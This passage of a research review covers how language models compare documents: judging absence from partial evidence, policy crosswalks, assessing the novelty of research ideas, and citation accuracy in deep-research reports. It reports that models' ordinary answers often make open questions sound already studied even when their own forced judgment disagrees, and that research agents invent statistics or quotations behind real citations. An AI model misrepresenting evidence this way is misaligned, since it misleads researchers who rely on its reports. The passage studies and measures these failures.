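meaning that it covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". A complete list of the talks in a conference's main track, for example, can't show that no talk in any track dealt with a subject.

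The researchers built 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and the same facts, but only one had evidence that covered the whole question. They also tested a "coverage certificate", in which the model states what the question covers, what the evidence covers, and whether the evidence is sufficient for a "no". For the whistleblower claim, it might read:

- **Question covers:** the full 2026 edition of the report, including annexes.
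- **Evidence covers:** five passages returned by a search for "audit".
- **Sufficient for a "no":** no.

The table gives the two kinds of error for three prompts.

| Model and prompt | Said "no" when the answer was unknown | Said "unknown" when "no" was justified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no rule given | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule stated | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, certificate | 13.3% | 11.0% |
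| Qwen3.5-9B, no rule given | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule stated | 26.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, certificate | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, no rule given | 76.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule stated | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B, certificate | 55.6% | 1.9% |

Stating the rule made every model less likely to say "no" without grounds. The certificate improved on the rule for Claude Haiku 4.5, helped Qwen less, and made Gemma say "no" too readily again. When certificates were wrong, the first mistake was usually in the description of what the evidence covered. A reader can easily check that line, so the certificate may be useful even when the model's verdict is wrong.

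The wording of the evidence affected accuracy more than the certificate did. When the evidence stated whether it was complete, and the prompt gave the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models answered both halves correctly in 95–100% of complete-and-partial pairs. With the same prompt, they did so in only 6–15% of pairs when they had to infer completeness from the type of source. They nearly always treated the partial source as complete.

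Two of the three models showed a similar weakness with real documents. Min and colleagues gave the models lists of paper titles from conference proceedings and asked whether any title contained a certain phrase. With the certificate prompt, all three models almost always answered "unknown" when the list covered only one of the two collections in question. When the list contained some titles from both, Qwen still answered "unknown" 92% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 12% of the time and Gemma 2%.

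Retrieved passages are only a sample of a document, so software that retrieves them should include a note about what it has left out, such as "5 of 212 passages from the report; the rest are not included". Someone pasting an excerpt can add a similar note.

The study ensured that the item in question was absent from the evidence. In practice, a model given the complete report could still overlook a sentence about "protected disclosures" and wrongly conclude that the report doesn't cover whistleblowers. Having the whole report lets a model justify answering "no", but only if it reads the report correctly.

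### Comparing one aspect at a time

Instead of asking for all the differences at once, the policy researcher could list the points that matter to her and have the model record each document's position on every point before comparing them. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, describe such a procedure for AI safety policies, which they call a crosswalk. They work at the Japan AI Safety Institute, and their list has 15 aspects, including security, transparency and international cooperation. The procedure runs as follows:

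1. Extract the activities that each document describes, with page numbers and word-for-word excerpts.
2. Assign each activity to one of the 15 aspects.
3. For each aspect, summarize what each document contains.
4. Compare the two summaries and describe the difference.
5. Score their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

If either document has nothing under an aspect, the score is automatically 0. Disagreement also scores 0, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether the report rejects a rule or never mentions it.

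The researcher would do better to replace the score with a named relation and to note why each empty cell is empty. She would also need narrower aspects, since the 15 categories are too broad to separate how often audits happen from how much access auditors get. Her table might look like this, with invented details in the last three rows.

| Aspect | Draft | Report | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often audits take place | Every twelve months | Every two years | Draft is stricter |
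| What auditors can examine | Paperwork only | AI systems | Draft is laxer |
| Publishing the results | Nothing found in the full text | Companies publish a summary | Only the report covers it |
| Who pays the auditor | The company | Not in the passages supplied | Unknown |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing found in the full text | Nothing found in the full text | Neither appears to cover it |

The first two rows would prevent the vague verdict that the draft is "stricter on audits". The last three rows would each score 0 in the crosswalk.

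Every step can still introduce errors. The model may put the draft's audit rule under "safety evaluation" and the report's under "governance", making it look as though each document lacks something the other has. The comparison uses summaries, so it will omit any qualification the summaries leave out, such as "most companies". Keeping the excerpts beside the summaries lets a reader check for both problems.

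There is no direct evidence yet that the crosswalk produces better comparisons than a simple request. Semitsu and colleagues ran it with five models on nine pairs of documents but didn't test a simple request alongside it. ChatGPT-5.2 did the extraction and sorting beforehand. These are the steps most likely to miss a passage, and the researchers didn't check them for errors.

They compared the models' similarity scores with those of three experts on two pairs of documents. The models' scores differed from the experts' by an average of one to two points on the six-level scale. The experts generally agreed more closely with each other, but they had all seen the same model-written summaries and comparisons, which may have drawn their scores together. Even so, their security scores for one pair were 0, 2 and 3. These differences are another reason to prefer quotations and a named relation over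 a numerical score.

The evidence for comparing documents aspect by aspect is mainly indirect. A list of aspects turns the open question "what is missing?" into narrower ones, such as "does the report cover who pays the auditor?". In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best prompt found by an automated search for better instructions also had the clinical-note checker go through a list of items. An empty cell may help much as the markers in AbsenceBench do, by giving the model something to attend to. Separate searches for each document and aspect should also make one-sided retrieval less likely, or at least easier to spot.

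A model can invent an entry when a cell is required, so the table needs "nothing found in the full text" and "not in the passages supplied" among its permitted entries. It also needs a place for provisions that fit none of the listed aspects. If the report recommends licensing AI developers and the researcher didn't list licensing, a table limited to her aspects will omit what may be the largest difference between the two documents.

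## Comparing a new research idea with earlier papers

Before starting a project, a researcher usually wants to know whether someone has already done it. To answer, a model would have to compare a short research question with every paper that might be relevant, but it has only a few of those papers in its context. It can mistakenly describe an open question as largely answered, which may lead the researcher to drop it, or present an old idea as new.

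*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, by Guy Zyskind of the University of Miami, examines the first mistake in detail. It finds that current models can usually identify an open question, but their ordinary answers often obscure the fact that it is open.

### Forty questions that reviewers accepted as new

Zyskind drew 40 questions from highly rated papers at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. None of the papers was public before July 2026, after the models were trained. The models could search only literature available before the conference's submission deadline, which excluded the paper that answered the question they were given. Reviewers had accepted the papers as new, which is evidence that the questions were open, though reviewers can miss earlier work.

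Each model answered every question twice, in separate sessions. For the ordinary answer, the user said they were about to start a project and asked whether the question had "already been studied". For the forced answer, the model had to choose YES (studied) or NO (not studied) and estimate the probability that an earlier study existed. It received the papers it had found for its ordinary answer, so both answers drew on the same evidence.

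Two AI models then labeled each ordinary answer "studied", "hedged" or "open". An answer counts as open only if it states that nobody has studied the question and describes earlier work in a way that fits. If it calls the question open but describes related papers as having done most of the work, it counts as hedged. The reporting gap compares the two kinds of reply:

Δ = 100 × [Pr(J = NO) − Pr(C = open)],

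where J is the forced judgment and C is the label of the ordinary answer. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions unstudied but plainly called only 8% of them open, a gap of 90 points. With 40 questions, that is 39 against 3.

| System | Judged unstudied | Plainly called open | Reporting gap (points) | Gap with a shared list of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 | 43 |
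| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 | 42 |

For the last column, every system received the papers Astra had found. The gap shrank for five systems and grew for Opus, so differences in search results explain some of the variation but not the gap.

One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper on simulating privacy decisions. Its forced answer was NO, with a 30% probability that an earlier study existed. The cited paper had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. Sol agreed that the paper differed in these ways after reading the full text.

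### Ladders of altered questions

Zyskind also built "ladders" of questions from published papers to control how close each question is to earlier work. The first rung is a question that a paper answers. The second changes one core part of that question: the task or setting, the method, the outcome, or the study design. The third changes two parts, and the fourth moves the question to a distant field.

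Suppose a paper has tested whether yearly outside audits reduce accidents at chemical plants by comparing plants before and after their first audit. A new idea could change one part of the question by asking about staff turnover instead of accidents, or two parts by also relying on interviews with managers. It could also move the question to a distant field by asking whether audits reduce errors in museum catalogs. The study kept an altered question only if searches found no paper that answers it.

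Another set consists of answered questions with the real names replaced by invented ones. The two sets contain 503 questions, and all six systems gave both kinds of reply to 100 of them. The systems' forced judgments were right 89–99% of the time, with studied and open questions weighted equally, but the reporting gaps on the open questions still ranged from 41 to 87 points.

The systems were vague specifically about open questions. In 88–100% of ordinary answers, they plainly reported that a question had been studied when the paper answering it was available.

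### Papers that seem closer than they are

Many of the answers overstated what a cited paper had done. The study used a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (answers the question) to grade both how much of the question an answer said a paper covered and how much the paper actually covered. A paper at grade 3 differs from the question in one core part, and a paper at grade 2 differs in several. An answer makes a "near-match claim" if the coverage it claims for a paper is a 3 or 4. The claim is wrong if an independent check grades the paper 2 or lower.

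On the accepted-paper questions, 34 of 43 near-match claims were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the cited papers separately. On the ladders, near-match claims were mostly right after one-part changes and mostly wrong after larger ones. The models later rejected 120 of the 138 wrong claims about larger changes. They also kept 230 of the 245 correct claims about one-part changes, so they weren't rejecting everything.

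These checks don't prove that the models knew better when they wrote their answers, because the checks gave them more to read. Full text was available for 538 of 551 checks, whereas the shared lists contained only titles, years and abstracts. Astra's corrected answers plainly called 92% of the accepted-paper questions open when they relied on checks of full texts, compared with 62% when they relied on checks of abstracts.

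Overstating a single paper can't explain all the hedging either, because there were fewer claims that a paper nearly matched the idea than answers that failed to call the question open. Some answers must have made the question sound already studied in other ways, for instance by describing several related papers as together covering it.

Zyskind tested the influence of close papers by asking each system the same open ladder question twice, each time with four papers. One list included the paper from which the ladder started, and the other replaced it with a paper that shared only the topic. Across the six systems, the replacement reduced hedging from 61% to 33%. In forced judgments, the systems still called the question open in more than 90% of cases with either list.

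The average combines results that differ by developer. Hedging fell by about 50 points in each OpenAI system, but by only 12 in Sonnet and 5 in Fable, and it rose by 2 in Opus. On the accepted-paper questions, removing the closest paper lowered hedging by 12 points more than removing a less related one. Repeating the same prompt changed the hedging rate by almost 7 points, so that effect is fairly small relative to the ordinary variation between runs.

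### Papers the model remembers

Anthropic's systems could name most of the replaced papers from memory, which may explain why replacing them had little effect. The study tested each system's memory by asking which work answers the original question, without supplying any papers. Replacing a paper reduced hedging by 47 points if the system could not name it from memory, but by only 14 points if it could. When only loosely related papers were supplied, 81% of the answers that named the missing paper contained hedging, compared with 17% of the others.

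Memory also explains much of Astra's uneven performance on questions that had been studied but whose answering paper was missing. Astra could recall 26 of the 40 papers, and it correctly judged 92% of the questions they answered as studied. It did so for 21% of the questions answered by the 14 papers it could not recall. When a researcher asks whether an idea is new, the model's answer therefore depends partly on whether it happened to learn the right paper, and the answer won't show which papers it failed to recall.

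Memory causes a different problem for tests that use older research. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* also uses RINoBench, a benchmark from *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026). Its ideas come from 2022 and 2023 conference submissions that reviewers graded for novelty. Current systems labeled 58% of the top-graded ideas as already studied, but only 28% of the bottom-graded ones. They also appeared to recognize 72% of the top-graded ideas, compared with 33% of the bottom-graded ones. This is probably because the best ideas became well-known papers, so the models were comparing each idea with the paper that grew out of it.

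### Capability and the gap

Among the 22 models Zyskind tested, more capable models tended to have larger reporting gaps. Zyskind gave every model the same 120 questions and papers, then compared the results with a public index of model capability using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Capability correlated with the accuracy of forced judgments at 0.65 and with the reporting gap at 0.81.

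Part of the second figure is due to how the gap is defined. If a weak model wrongly judges that open questions have already been studied, the first term of its gap is low, so the gap can be small or even negative although the model's answers are no better. More directly, the share of accepted-paper questions that models plainly called open also fell with capability, at a correlation of −0.75.

The pattern is less certain among the 16 current models, where the correlation with the gap was 0.59 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.89). Remembering more papers doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the correlation across all 22 models stayed at 0.78 when adjusted for recall. The cause is unknown, but capable models may write more about related work, which gives a reader more reasons to think the question is nearly settled.

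### Rebuilding the answer

The study's correction assembles a new answer from the model's separate replies. A fixed template puts the forced judgment first, followed by what the closest paper leaves unanswered, according to the model's check of that paper, and then a list of the other papers as related work. The model doesn't write the final text, so it can't reintroduce the overstatement.

The template raised the share of accepted-paper questions that Astra plainly called open from 8% to 95% with Astra's original search results. Across all six systems, with shared lists, it raised the share from 52% to 92%. Telling a model to state its judgment first raised the share only to 63%. The opening sentence then matched the forced judgment 91% of the time, but the paragraphs after it still described earlier work as answering much of the question. The template works better because it also replaces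 those descriptions.

This success largely follows from the method, because an answer that starts from the forced judgment will classify a question as open about as often as that judgment does. It will also repeat the judgment's mistakes. In their rebuilt answers with shared lists, Opus and Fable classified only 85% and 82% of the open questions as open, the same rates as in their forced judgments.

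Rewording the request to ask which published studies had addressed the question and what they found, rather than whether anyone had studied it, worked nearly as well as the template. On 30 open questions from the ladders and the invented names, Astra's share of plainly open answers rose from 3% to 80% with the new wording and to 83% with the template. Sonnet's rose from 47% to 90% and 93%, respectively. Asking "Is this research question novel?" had the opposite effect and produced the largest gaps of any wording, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. A researcher would do better to ask for the studies and their findings, and then decide what is missing.

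### How much of the hedging is caution

Some hedging is reasonable, because a forced NO can come with considerable doubt. With shared lists, Astra's average estimate of the probability that an earlier study existed was 25%, and Opus's was 34%. A flat statement that nobody has studied the question would hide that doubt from the researcher. Failing to find a study also doesn't prove that none exists, a distinction Min and colleagues tested with incomplete evidence. It would probably be most accurate to reply that none of the papers found answers the question, and then explain what the closest one leaves out.

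The labels may also penalize accurate answers. When an idea differs from a published paper in only one part, the paper already covers most of the idea, but an answer that says so is labeled as hedged. Replacing the close paper reduced Astra's hedging most on these one-part questions, by 80 points, compared with 25 points on two-part questions.

But caution doesn't explain everything. Sol's average estimate of the chance of an earlier study was only 8%, yet it plainly called just 57% of the questions open. On the ladders and the questions with invented names, systems put the chance of an earlier study at 10% or less in 210 cases. In 127 of those cases, the system's ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

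The study relies heavily on AI graders. The two models that labeled the answers agreed on 87% of them overall, and on 78% of the accepted-paper answers with supplied papers. That much disagreement couldn't create a 90-point gap, but it makes the 22-point gaps less certain. Astra was both a test subject and the independent grader of cited papers. The other systems still rejected 25 of the 28 wrong claims in their own answers, so that result doesn't depend on Astra agreeing with itself. Most of the questions are about machine learning, where much of the literature is online, and results might differ in other fields.

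It is also unclear whether hedged answers discourage researchers. Zyskind had AI models act as readers deciding what to do with a project. They advised explaining what the project adds after 84% of answers that failed to call the question open, compared with 23% of answers that plainly called it open. That is sound advice for almost any proposal, and only one of 240 answers led a reader to recommend dropping the project. The rebuilt answers barely changed the overall rate of advice to explain the project's contribution for one pair of readers (52% to 49%) but lowered it from 70% to 39% for another. How people would respond remains untested.

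### Old ideas that sound new

Other studies have found the opposite error. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,684 papers from a 2023 language-processing conference with reviewers' comments on their novelty. A model receives the passages in which the authors describe their contribution and has to assess how new it is. The task doesn't supply the earlier papers, so the model must compare the authors' claims with what it learned in training.

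Wu and colleagues conclude that current models have a limited understanding of novelty. An Information Matters article about the benchmark, *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (2026), describes general-purpose models as too positive and some specialized ones as too critical. Authors present their work favorably, so a model that sees only their description has little basis for criticism.

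NovBench's measure of correctness is fairly lenient. It compares the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments:

DistAcc = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − tᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the model's share of comments of type i and tᵢ is the reviewers' share. If the model's comments are 80% positive, 10% neutral and 10% negative, and the reviewers' are 50%, 20% and 30%, the score is 0.7. A model could score a perfect 1 by matching the proportions while praising the very points that the reviewers disputed.

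*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares research questions written by models with questions reconstructed from published papers. Two experts and two judge models assessed 50 pairs for how non-obvious the questions were. One expert preferred the question from the published paper in 78% of pairs, and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the question from GPT-5.5 in 82%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%. The experts found many of the generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers.

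The comparison was slightly uneven because it set the best of five generated questions against a single reference question. If the judges' scores determined which of the five was best, the selection would have favored questions that appeal to judges. The experts also agreed on only 60% of pairs. Still, both experts favored the authors' questions, while both judges favored the model's.

The same model can make both errors, depending on the question and the papers supplied. Zyskind asked Astra to grade the novelty of research questions from 1 to 5. Questions that had already been studied averaged 1.10 when the list included the paper that answered them and 3.42 when it didn't. Open questions, supplied with papers that were about as loosely related, averaged 3.27. Without the answering paper, Astra graded old questions at least as highly as new ones, although its direct estimates of whether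 a study existed separated the two groups fairly well. A novelty grade seems to depend more on how much a question differs from the supplied papers than on how much it differs from the literature as a whole.

Models can still exaggerate an idea's novelty when they are given the crucial earlier paper. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a paper that already established the central contribution, then had them write research proposals. People examined 175 proposals. The models recognized the paper as relevant in 137, but correctly credited it with the contribution in only 61. In others, they cited the paper and still claimed the mechanism as their own.

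In some proposals, the claim of novelty moved to another detail, but 37 of these 71 details were already in the same paper. These failures resemble the errors models make when both policy documents are attached.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Systems that generate research ideas often use a model to select the novel ones. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such judgments of novelty are. They used papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, choosing those whose reviewers agreed about their originality. The novel group came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area, and the less novel group from rejected papers in the bottom tenth. The researchers also paired the novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt.

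In one version of the prompt, the judge read that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and it had to pick the novel one. A second version omitted the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs that included a generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 points lower with the second version, and below 50%.

The 52.6-point drop in accuracy between the two prompts shows that the verdicts are unstable, even if some of the labels are wrong. A pair that gets the same verdict under both prompts adds equally to both accuracy scores, so the verdicts must differ on at least 52.6% of pairs. They differed on 55.8%. Ties counted as errors, so some of this disagreement may reflect indecision.

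The labels for generated ideas assume that a quick idea from an older model is less novel than a top conference paper. A computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing the sources and agreed with the labels every time. The strongest judge had got most of those pairs wrong.

No judge was reliably robust. When the test used only human-written ideas, changing the prompt shifted Claude Opus 4.6's results by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by about 7, but GPT-5.4 no longer looked steadier once the test included generated ideas. Giving judges less time to reason usually made little difference, and some did better.

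A correct verdict can also be a lucky guess. According to Zyskind, *Nov-Gauge* (2026), a benchmark by Guoqiang Zhang and colleagues, found unsupported explanations even where models had correctly judged the overlap between papers.

### Retrieving papers and comparing each contribution

An obvious remedy is to find the relevant papers first. Several systems, such as OpenNovelty (Ming Zhang and colleagues, 2026), split a new paper into its main contributions, search for related work, and compare the two piece by piece. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process of extracting a submission's content, retrieving and summarizing related work, and making a structured comparison. The system in *What Is Novel?* (2026) is also trained on nearly 80,000 peer reviews so that its judgments resemble reviewers'.

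Readers can check such a comparison because each verdict points to a particular paper. But the evaluations often measure agreement with human reviewers. Afzal and colleagues, for example, used 182 annotated submissions to ICLR 2025. Agreement is evidence that the assessments are sensible, but it doesn't show that they depend on the retrieved papers. A model could reach the reviewers' conclusion from memory or from the submission's own description of the work.

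Retrieval alone helped surprisingly little in experiments by Sternlicht and colleagues. Adding five abstracts of related work improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some judges. They also examined ten cases in which retrieval turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but rejected that combination after it was given a paper on each concept. In another, the judge first identified an idea as a mixture of known components, then called it novel because the retrieved papers didn't contain it. Because these cases were chosen for the harm retrieval had done, they show how it can mislead a judge but not how often it does.

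The second error is treating a gap in the search results as a gap in the literature. *NoveltyScope* (2026) describes a system with explicit rules against this. One model argues that a paper isn't novel, another argues that it is, and a third assigns the score. The model arguing for novelty must name a specific, supported difference from earlier work, and may not cite sparse search results or the absence of a refuting paper as evidence. These rules are sensible, though a model may not always follow them.

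More elaborate searching didn't solve the problem either. Sternlicht and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol unlimited web searches, and it scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, at ten times the cost. Because the models were different, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

They also retested the novelty checker from Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025). *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* had reported about 13% higher agreement for this checker than for earlier approaches. This time, the cheapest simple prompt outscored it and another dedicated checker by 8 to 29 points. Four people worked on both papers, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the result. The result suggests that a checker's success on one set of ideas may not carry over to another.

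In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a test that depends more directly on the retrieved papers. They disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals and put each original among up to 19 related papers. A good check should reject a proposal when the original is among those papers and accept it when the original is removed. They also collected 400 generated ideas that later papers partly carried out, which a check should accept.

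Their own system, ClaimNov, extracts a few claims from each proposal and rates how fully each retrieved claim covers them, from 1 to 5. It rescales the ratings to values e between 0 and 1, sorts them from highest to lowest, and calculates the coverage of a claim c as

a(c) = (e₁ + ½e₂ + ¼e₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …).

The claim's novelty is 1 − a(c). Because the coverage a(c) is an average, if one paper fully covers a claim and nine others are unrelated, the coverage is about 0.5 and the claim scores as half novel even though it isn't new. For the final verdict, a stronger model receives this score along with the individual matches and the abstracts behind them.

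ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers and named the right source for 366. It wrongly rejected 1.5% of the ideas that were later realized, compared with 11.8% when the judge did not have the claim-by-claim profile. Liu and colleagues inserted one established contribution into each of 100 otherwise new proposals. ClaimNov kept 91 of them, while the best existing check kept 76. Assessing each contribution separately lets a system identify the borrowed part without rejecting the whole proposal.

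These results are stronger evidence about comparison than about search, because the original was always among at most 20 papers, whereas a real search has to find it among millions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguises, generated the later-realized ideas and gave ClaimNov's final verdicts, so proposals written by people might be harder.

Most of this work covers computer science. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a test with 85 cases from 12 mostly different fields. Of these, 45 have no real overlap, which tests whether a system can report that it found none. The main score gives a shared mechanism more weight than a shared dataset, but it averages only the 40 cases with overlap, so a system that invents overlaps in the other 45 could still score well.

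The most direct evidence for checking each contribution comes from a test on 240 flawed proposals. Du and colleagues gave two revision methods the same earlier paper and specified which contribution it established. One method revised the proposal directly. The other, RINI, linked each claim to a passage in the paper, checked whether any remaining difference was new, and then made at most four small edits. Human annotators judged 39.1% of the direct revisions successful, compared with 72.2% of RINI's.

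Across all 360 proposals in the test, direct revision introduced new errors about contributions in 29, and RINI introduced none. RINI's checks may not explain the whole difference, because its edits also differed in size. Both methods were also given the right paper and what it had established, information that a researcher asking whether an idea is new usually doesn't have.

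## Research reports and their citations

A deep-research system uses a language model to search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. The policy researcher could ask such a system how her draft compares with existing recommendations on auditing AI companies. The report might compare it with twenty documents, and she is unlikely to open them all.

### How a claim grows stronger

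Searching and reading are separate actions in these systems. As *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes, a search returns each page's title, address and a short snippet, and the system must fetch a page to get its text. It could therefore write about a page it knows only from a snippet. An error might develop like this:

1. A search finds the report and returns a snippet that mentions "regular independent audits". The system does not open the report.
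2. The system notes that the report recommends regular independent audits, which is accurate.
3. It merges this note with notes on four other documents, most of which recommend yearly audits, and writes that leading reports recommend yearly audits.
4. The final text tells the researcher that her draft matches the report on audit frequency, and links to the report.

The link works and the report discusses audits, but it recommends them every two years. The system made the comparison without the report's text in its input.

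In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured where errors enter three open-source systems. Each system divides its work among several agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own tasks. The researchers sampled sentences from each agent and compared them with the material that agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material did not fully support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

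| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarizing one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarizing all the pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made mistakes much less often when they handled one page at a time than when they combined several. The difference may partly reflect the models used, because two of the systems gave different tasks to different models, and AI-Q used a small model for its research notes. But comparing documents always involves combining sources, so the result is a reason for caution. An incomplete citation is also especially harmful in a comparison, since a reader given a link to only one of the two documents can check only half the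 claim.

Later agents can repeat an earlier agent's error. Hirsch and colleagues traced one chain in which a search agent invented a claim and the agents after it repeated the claim accurately, so checking only the last step would have found nothing wrong.

TrajectoryKit, which ran entirely on a small model, often cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality, so a good quality score is weak evidence that a report's statistics are real.

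An automated judge found the mistakes, and its labels exactly matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. The individual rates are therefore approximate, but the gap between handling one page and many is too large for this imprecision to explain.

The researchers also tried two simple changes to AI-Q. One replaced the merged notes with snippets from the cited pages, and the other told the final agent not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to 70%. The averages had standard errors of three to four points, so the improvement is promising but uncertain.

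### Unsupported interpretation

A claim can be overstated without containing an invented fact. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on document work that reporters do. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, including 150 news articles and 145 legal documents. They asked five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, and supplied 10, 100 or all 300 documents, though ChatGPT accepted at most 100.

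Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM, which gives citations for its answers, and 40% for each of the other two tools. With only 15 responses from NotebookLM and 25 from the other two combined, that difference could be due to chance. Even if the responses were a random sample, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%.

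Most of the errors were interpretations that the documents did not support. The tools stated a document's audience or purpose without any basis in the text. They also presented attributed opinions as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok at a hearing. In a more serious case, ChatGPT presented the possible TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention.

Hagar and colleagues conclude that models invent interpretations, not facts. That is slightly too strong, because several of the hallucinations included fabricated quotations.

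A model can easily create a false difference between two documents by dropping an attribution. Suppose a researcher's rule requires audits every twelve months, and the model compares it with a report that recommends them every two years but quotes an expert who wants them every six months. If the model doesn't attribute the six-month figure to the expert, the report appears to recommend it, and the researcher's rule looks laxer than the report's when it is actually stricter.

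One of the five questions asked for a comparison of two named documents, a Supreme Court decision and a *Washington Post* article about the case. Both documents were in every set the researchers supplied, but ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated every time they answered this question. The published counts imply that this was five of their five responses, compared with five of their 20 responses to the other questions.

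This fits the idea that comparisons lead to interpretation, but it is only one question about one pair of documents. One person labeled all the responses, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed. Some labels must have been hard to decide, such as whether a newspaper article is "written for a general audience". Hagar and colleagues describe their results as directional, and the tools they tested date from July and August 2025.

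### Do the citations support the claims?

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and deep-research systems on a larger scale, using 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

Their method splits an answer into statements and fetches the full text of every source the answer lists. It then builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In grid C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In grid F, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Multiplying the grids cell by cell leaves a 1 only for correct citations, which gives two of the main measures:

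citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

In the paper's example, an answer contains seven citations, four of them correct, and there are ten cases in which a source supports a statement. Its citation accuracy is 4/7 (57%), and its citation thoroughness is 4/10 (40%). A third measure is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.

The other five measures cover one-sided answers, overconfident answers, the share of statements that address the question, listed sources that the answer never cites, and the share of sources the answer needs. The table shows results from August 2025.

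| System | Sources listed | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
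| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

A long list of sources did not guarantee that a product's statements were supported. YouChat listed three times as many sources as GPT-5 deep research, but its share of unsupported statements was six times as high. The two GPT-5 rows also differ greatly, so how a product uses a model seems to matter a lot.

The paper reports that 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support in any listed source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. It is unclear how both figures could be right, unless most of the accurate citations were attached to statements judged irrelevant. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten percentage points below the figure in the table.

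A model judged whether each source supported each statement, and its judgments correlated only moderately with people's (0.62) across 100 checks. The researchers also could not retrieve about 15% of the web pages, some of which may have contained the missing support. The audit is good evidence that unsupported statements were common in 2025, but not a reliable ranking of the systems, all of which have probably changed since.

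Many of the questions on debated issues assumed an answer, for example by asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. The deep-research systems gave only one side in 55% to 95% of cases. Similarly, if the researcher asks why her draft is stricter than the report, she may get a cited list of ways it is stricter and nothing about the ways it is laxer.

### References that do not exist

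In the extreme case, a model cites a work that doesn't exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and searched for their 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. The models had no search tools, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. The share of citations that failed the check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

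These rates depend heavily on how closely a citation has to match a database entry. The title makes up 60% of the match score, and the authors and the year make up 20% each. A citation with the right authors and year but a title similarity of 50% scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70. The strict rule requires 80, so that citation counts as hallucinated. Lowering the requirement to 65 reduces the range to 9.3–23.8% and the rate across all citations from about 42% to 17%.

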